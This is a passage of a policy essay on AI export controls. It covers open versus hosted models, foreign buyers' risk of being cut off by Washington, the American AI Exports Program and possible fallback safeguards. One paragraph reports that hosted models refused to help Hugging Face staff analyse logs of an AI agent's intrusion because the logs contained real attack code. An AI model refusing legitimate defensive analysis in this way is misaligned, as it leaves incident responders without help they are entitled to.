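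On those figures, withholding a leading model's weights might give defenders about half a year, or longer if the model is an unusual advance. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said its results did not predict whether open models would match them.

The short gap is partly a result of earlier releases. Each developer can say that its model adds little because a similar one is already public, but each release also helps others build the next model. If every developer reasons this way, dangerous abilities spread faster than any of them may have wanted, even though each was right about its own model.

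### Who keeps the choice

Supporters of publication say it preserves choice, because no company or government can cut users off. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening, which could not have happened to a company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AISI stresses the risks of open weights, but it also sees a benefit in providers being unable to change or retire a published model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign governments and businesses learned from the suspension to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. They present GLM-5.2 as a response to the suspension, but Z.ai must have trained the model before then, so only the release timing and marketing can have been a response.

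Independence from a provider can also help in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, completed the analysis without sending sensitive evidence to another company. Commey notes that nobody has tested how often hosted models refuse such requests, so this one case can't show how large the benefit usually is.

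The opposing argument is that publication lets users keep running a model but takes away the public's choice to stop them, even if the model turns out to help people make weapons or attack hospitals. Fable 5 could be withdrawn in an evening, which was a serious drawback if the government was wrong about the risk and the main protection if it was right. No government could do the same to GLM-5.2. The people harmed by a published model may also never have used it or had any say in its release.

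A developer can give some users, such as a hospital or an incident-response team, much of the protection that publication offers by giving them a private copy of the model. Anthropic in effect did this for the Pentagon, whose classified version of Claude kept running throughout the dispute. This approach keeps the number of copies small and lets the developer choose recipients who will guard them. But it helps only the customers the developer selects, and a government can forbid developers from giving copies to foreigners.

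Users have a stronger case for publication when a model's worst plausible misuse is limited, because they gain lasting access and the public gives up little. The loss of control matters more if a model might enable mass harm, and users lose less by waiting if an equivalent open model is likely to appear within months anyway. Models between these extremes are harder to judge. A developer that is unsure where its model belongs can host it first and publish the weights later, but it cannot recall weights once they are published.

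## How foreign buyers respond to the threat of being cut off

A foreign hospital that builds its software around an American model can lose access through a decision in Washington, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. The power to withdraw access has option value for the United States, but it creates a risk for buyers that they may find worth reducing. Once buyers protect themselves, a cut-off hurts them less and the threat of one gives Washington less influence.

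European officials complained about the risk of being cut off within days of the suspension. But the best-known projects that commentators described as responses to the suspension had begun months before it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the power to cut buyers off undermines itself has five steps.

1. Buyers commit first. A ministry spends months building on a model, and the supplier can still withdraw it afterwards.
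2. The supplier's government can order the withdrawal.
3. Buyers have reason to doubt a promise not to do so, because the government may gain more from breaking it once they depend on the product.
4. Buyers foresee this, so they buy less or pay for an alternative.
5. The alternatives make later cut-offs less effective.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain the second step in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or deny others access. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian service for payment messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman also expect states that fear being watched or cut off to look for ways around the hub. The servers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are hubs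 for hosted models, but buyers can run a model with published weights without going through a hub.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later. A government promises patents to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors who expect this invest less. Washington likewise has reason to promise steady access while foreign buyers are choosing a supplier, but once they have built on American models, a threat to cut them off becomes a stronger bargaining tool. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by binding itself to a rule than by choosing the best policy afresh each time.

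Whether buyers pay for a fallback depends on its cost and on how likely they think a cut-off is. Suppose an abrupt cut-off would cost a ministry 100 units, or 30 if it had a fallback, and the fallback costs 5 a year. The fallback would save 70 in a cut-off, so it is worth having if the chance of one is above about 7% a year (5 ÷ 70). A ministry that raised its estimate from 2% to 10% after June 2026 would therefore pay for a fallback. It might still buy as much American AI as before, but it could resist a threat to cut it off more easily.

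The argument that buyers will switch suppliers fails if no alternative is good enough, or if buyers trust the supplier's government to keep its promises for the sake of its reputation. A country that hopes to sell AI for decades loses future sales when it breaks a promise. Those losses matter less to officials who face an urgent security risk and may have left office before the sales disappear.

### What governments have done since June

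On 14 June the European Commission said American measures "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A spokesman said the episode was another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called for quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. She also asked for cooperation on powerful models and called Europe a trusted partner (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

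Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly lost access to the two Claude models while it was evaluating them, according to Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. The order, which Washington justified on security grounds, may therefore have interrupted an ally's security tests.

| Public body | Statement | Money | Signed contract | Working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
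| European Commission | Called in June for less dependence on foreign technology | None in the reported remarks | None in the reported remarks | Shared supercomputers, from before June |
| Rio de Janeiro's city government | Argued in April for independence from foreign platforms | Unknown | Unknown | Six open models, presented in April |
| United Arab Emirates | Unknown | $30 billion for the first phase of Stargate UAE, planned before June | Agreement with Washington, May 2025 | Two finished data centre buildings, and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen |
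| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A national model built on Qwen |

The Qwen-based models in the last two rows are taken from an essay by Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July, so work on them must have been well advanced by 12 June. All the systems in the table therefore predate the suspension, or nearly do. By December, governments had had less than six months to react, which is enough time to make a speech but seldom enough to approve a budget, run a tender and build a data centre. It will take another year or two to see whether the European statements lead to anything.

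The Emirates have so far moved closer to Washington, and the Emirati AI company G42 has reportedly even discussed selling a majority stake to American firms. This doesn't fit the argument that a threatened buyer will look for an alternative. A buyer that wants the newest chips and can't get anything comparable elsewhere may decide that it is safer to satisfy the supplier.

### Projects that had begun before the suspension

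Three projects that launched in June were under way before the suspension: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Japanese system called Fugu and an open model from Rio de Janeiro. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "none of this was coincidence" and present the launches as responses to the Commerce Department.

Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) presented Rio 3 Open, a family of six models, on 2 April, ten weeks before Fable 5 went offline. João Carabetta, the head of the city's technology company, was already promising AI solutions "without depending on foreign platforms". PromptLayer's catalogue page *Rio-3.0-Open* indicates that at least one of the models was created even earlier, on 26 January. The city may have timed its June release to exploit the news, but it had started the project and chosen its political purpose long before.

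Rio 3.0 Open is an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen3. The city can run it on local machines, which protects it from losing the service overnight, but it will depend on Alibaba or another developer for its next base model.

The suspension changed how Sakana AI advertised Fugu, a product that was already nearly ready. Fugu is a small language model that divides a task among larger models from other companies. Sakana AI developed it from two research papers posted in December 2025 and was recruiting outside testers by 24 April. The company's April announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promoted performance and the convenience of a single connection, and did not mention export controls. At the launch on 22 June, the company promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

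The new promise was also too strong. According to *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model That Claims Fable 5 Performance*, a blog post by the software vendor Pokee AI, Fugu drew on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at launch. If the US government restricted one of these, Fugu could send work to the other two, but if it restricted all three, Fugu would have only its own small model until Sakana added the open models it planned to include.

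These dates rule out the suspension as the origin of the projects, but they fit the broader argument. Inventors in Kydland and Prescott's example invest less even before the government breaks its promise, and foreign buyers were already worried before June. In comments to the Commerce Department in December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, linked the rise of "sovereign AI" projects to anxiety about foreign control. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* described American chip policy as inconsistent, since the Trump administration had loosened limits on chip exports while Congress was pushing to tighten them. It recommended that like-minded countries spread their digital infrastructure among themselves.

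### The American AI Exports Program

The US government has tried to answer these worries. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February, the director of the White House science office offered other governments sovereign infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control" through the program. He said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours," and added that the United States wasn't trying to lock buyers in.

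The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed terms in April. Each group of companies must cover five layers: hardware and data centres, data systems, models, security, and applications. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's country can supply the hardware or the models, but only for a package sold in that country. Applicants must explain who will own and operate the system, but the owner does not have to be the buyer.

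The agency also warned that selection does not guarantee an export licence. The benefits it lists include faster licence reviews, diplomatic help and referrals for finance, but not a commitment to keep supplying a buyer who has already built on the package. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* therefore interprets "it's yours" as a promise about where the infrastructure is and who operates it, and advises partners not to treat the phrase as a promise of autonomy.

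After a cut-off, a buyer would keep more control over some layers of its AI system than others. It would keep its chips and any open-weight models but lose access to hosted ones. Its security software would still run but would become less useful without updates. A ministry that owns its data centre outright could therefore still lose the service it built the centre to provide.

The November rule on remote access makes the conflict worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted American companies from its new licence requirement for Brazil and Indonesia, so an American cloud company can bring chips to Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can import its own. IFP had recommended both countries as priority markets for the exports program.

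In the same week, the Commerce Department chose the program's first 33 groups of companies and promised them priority in export reviews. The program is now called American SI Exports, for "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Companies could start proposing specific foreign sales on 30 November, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, so in early December it was too soon to know what buyers would sign.

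American officials disagree on whether buyers should want control. Consensus Drift contrasts Kratsios with Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who called digital sovereignty a trap on 23 June. Helberg argued that countries that insist on owning their chips, data and models will spend heavily to copy last year's technology. He wanted them to innovate in coalitions of trusted partners instead. The essay accepts his warning about building everything at home but adds that governments also build infrastructure for continuity and bargaining power. Neither official explained what would stop Washington from withdrawing the technology that partners rely on.

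### Whether cloud services hold buyers better than hardware

IFP urged the Commerce Department to favour cloud services run by American companies over hardware sales. Customers can often start using existing data centres at once, while a new one may take years to build. Cloud providers then earn continuing revenue from computing power, software platforms and applications. A Chinese rival would have to match all three to win the customer, whereas a country that bought only American chips could run Chinese software on them. IFP calls this advantage "stickiness". It also argues, on security grounds, that American operators can check who their customers are and "revoke access if necessary".

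The dependence that worries buyers is part of the attraction for Washington. IFP recognises that most countries want American technology without depending on America. It suggests placing data centres in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data even while a chip is processing it. These measures would prevent an American operator from reading a ministry's files, but the operator could still close the ministry's account.

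The evidence that customers find it hard to switch AI suppliers is mixed. Developers on OpenRouter can replace a hosted model by changing a name in their code, while the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. Customers seem to stay because of the software, approvals and habits they have built around a model, which renting computing power does not create by itself. Cloud services that include applications and data systems probably keep customers better than hardware does in normal times, but hardware keeps more of its value if the supplier cuts the customer off.

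Buyers also have more reason to protect themselves when a service is hard to leave. If a deeply integrated cloud service raised the ministry's loss from a cutoff from 100 to 150, and its loss with a fallback stayed at 30, the fallback would be worth having once the yearly risk of a cutoff reached 4%, rather than 7%. A supplier that makes leaving harder therefore has to make its promises of continued access more believable, or cautious buyers will hold back at the start.

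### Safeguards that need Washington's agreement

| Safeguard | What it costs | Where someone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The people the order targets keep access for longer | 90 days for existing rentals under BIS's November rule |
| Published criteria | Time to write them, and evaders learn where the limits are | The same rule's threshold for computing power |
| Expiry date on a restriction | Officials have to act again to keep it | Missing from the June order |
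| Contract guarantees | The supplier gives up some control or accepts a financial risk | The Pentagon's separate copy of Claude |
| Several suppliers | Repeated engineering, testing and approval | Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip |
| Minimal domestic fallback | Yearly spending on a weaker system | Rio's open models |

The first four need the American government or a supplier to agree. A notice period would have helped most in June. Washington and Anthropic settled in 18 days, so with 30 days' notice nobody would have had to lose access if the talks had moved as fast without the pressure of a shutdown. But if the flaw was as dangerous as officials feared, attackers would have had up to a month to use it. A better compromise would immediately restrict the dangerous function, such as help with hacking, and give notice before withdrawing everything else. Even this takes preparation, as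 Anthropic's new classifier did in June.

Published criteria let a buyer judge its own risk. BIS's November rule has a numerical threshold, but foreign companies could comment on it only after it took effect. BIS also said it would consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. A data centre that followed every rule could still lose its supply of chips because its government tolerated evasion by others.

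An expiry date protects buyers only if it ends a restriction. The one on G42's licence exemption puts pressure on the company. If Lutnick's June order had lapsed automatically after 30 days, delay would have helped Anthropic's customers. Officials would have had to justify an extension, and they would have lost some bargaining power because Anthropic could have waited for the order to run out.

No company can promise that its government will never issue an export order, but it can promise customers a private copy of the model, help with moving to a rival, or compensation. Washington could still forbid a private copy for a foreign ministry. Compensation would come closest to what Kydland and Prescott had in mind, especially if the American government paid it, because breaking the promise would then cost the government money. IFP notes that the federal Development Finance Corporation already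 insures overseas projects against expropriation and war. Similar insurance could cover foreign buyers against an American cut-off.

Consensus Drift recommends that Washington offer "assurance" rather than a guarantee. Washington would make commitments on access and licensing that outlast elections, but would not have to supply a country that becomes an adversary or uses the technology against American interests. This exception is reasonable, but it weakens the promise if Washington alone decides when it applies. An independent court or arbitrator could make the exception more credible, but would slow decisions in an emergency.

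### Safeguards that buyers can arrange themselves

Buyers can add a second supplier without having to trust anyone's promise. If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If both suppliers are American and one government order could cut off both, the risk stays close to 5%. Fugu's first pool of models had this weakness. A European or open-weight model would add more protection than a third American one, even if it performed worse.

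García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that only the United States and China can hope to control every layer of AI, so other countries should pool a small reserve of computing power, enough to move critical work, test models and keep operating during a disruption. Such a coalition would still depend on foreign suppliers, but it could survive a cut-off while it negotiated. Their examples include EuroHPC, through which European countries share supercomputers, although they say it falls short of their full proposal.

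In June, customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, and Fable 5 returned within three weeks. Accounts that describe access as lost outright with no recourse therefore overstate the damage. A fallback is worth having in case of a wider order, which could do much more harm.

Many governments could obtain the smallest useful fallback, such as the 24 chips needed to run GLM-5.2. Serving a whole health system would take far more chips, so a government would have to decide in advance which tasks come first. It would also have to pay staff to test the fallback regularly, because software that nobody uses may not work in an emergency.

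After the suspension, The Korea Times published a column titled *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, and a fallback is an option in this sense. A fallback reduces Washington's bargaining power but may also increase American sales. Suppose an American system would benefit the ministry by 9 a year, and the ministry puts the risk of a cut-off at 10%. Without a fallback, the expected loss is 10 a year, which exceeds the benefit, so the ministry won't buy. With a fallback, the expected loss falls to 3 and the fallback costs 5, which leaves a gain of 1, so the American system is worth buying.
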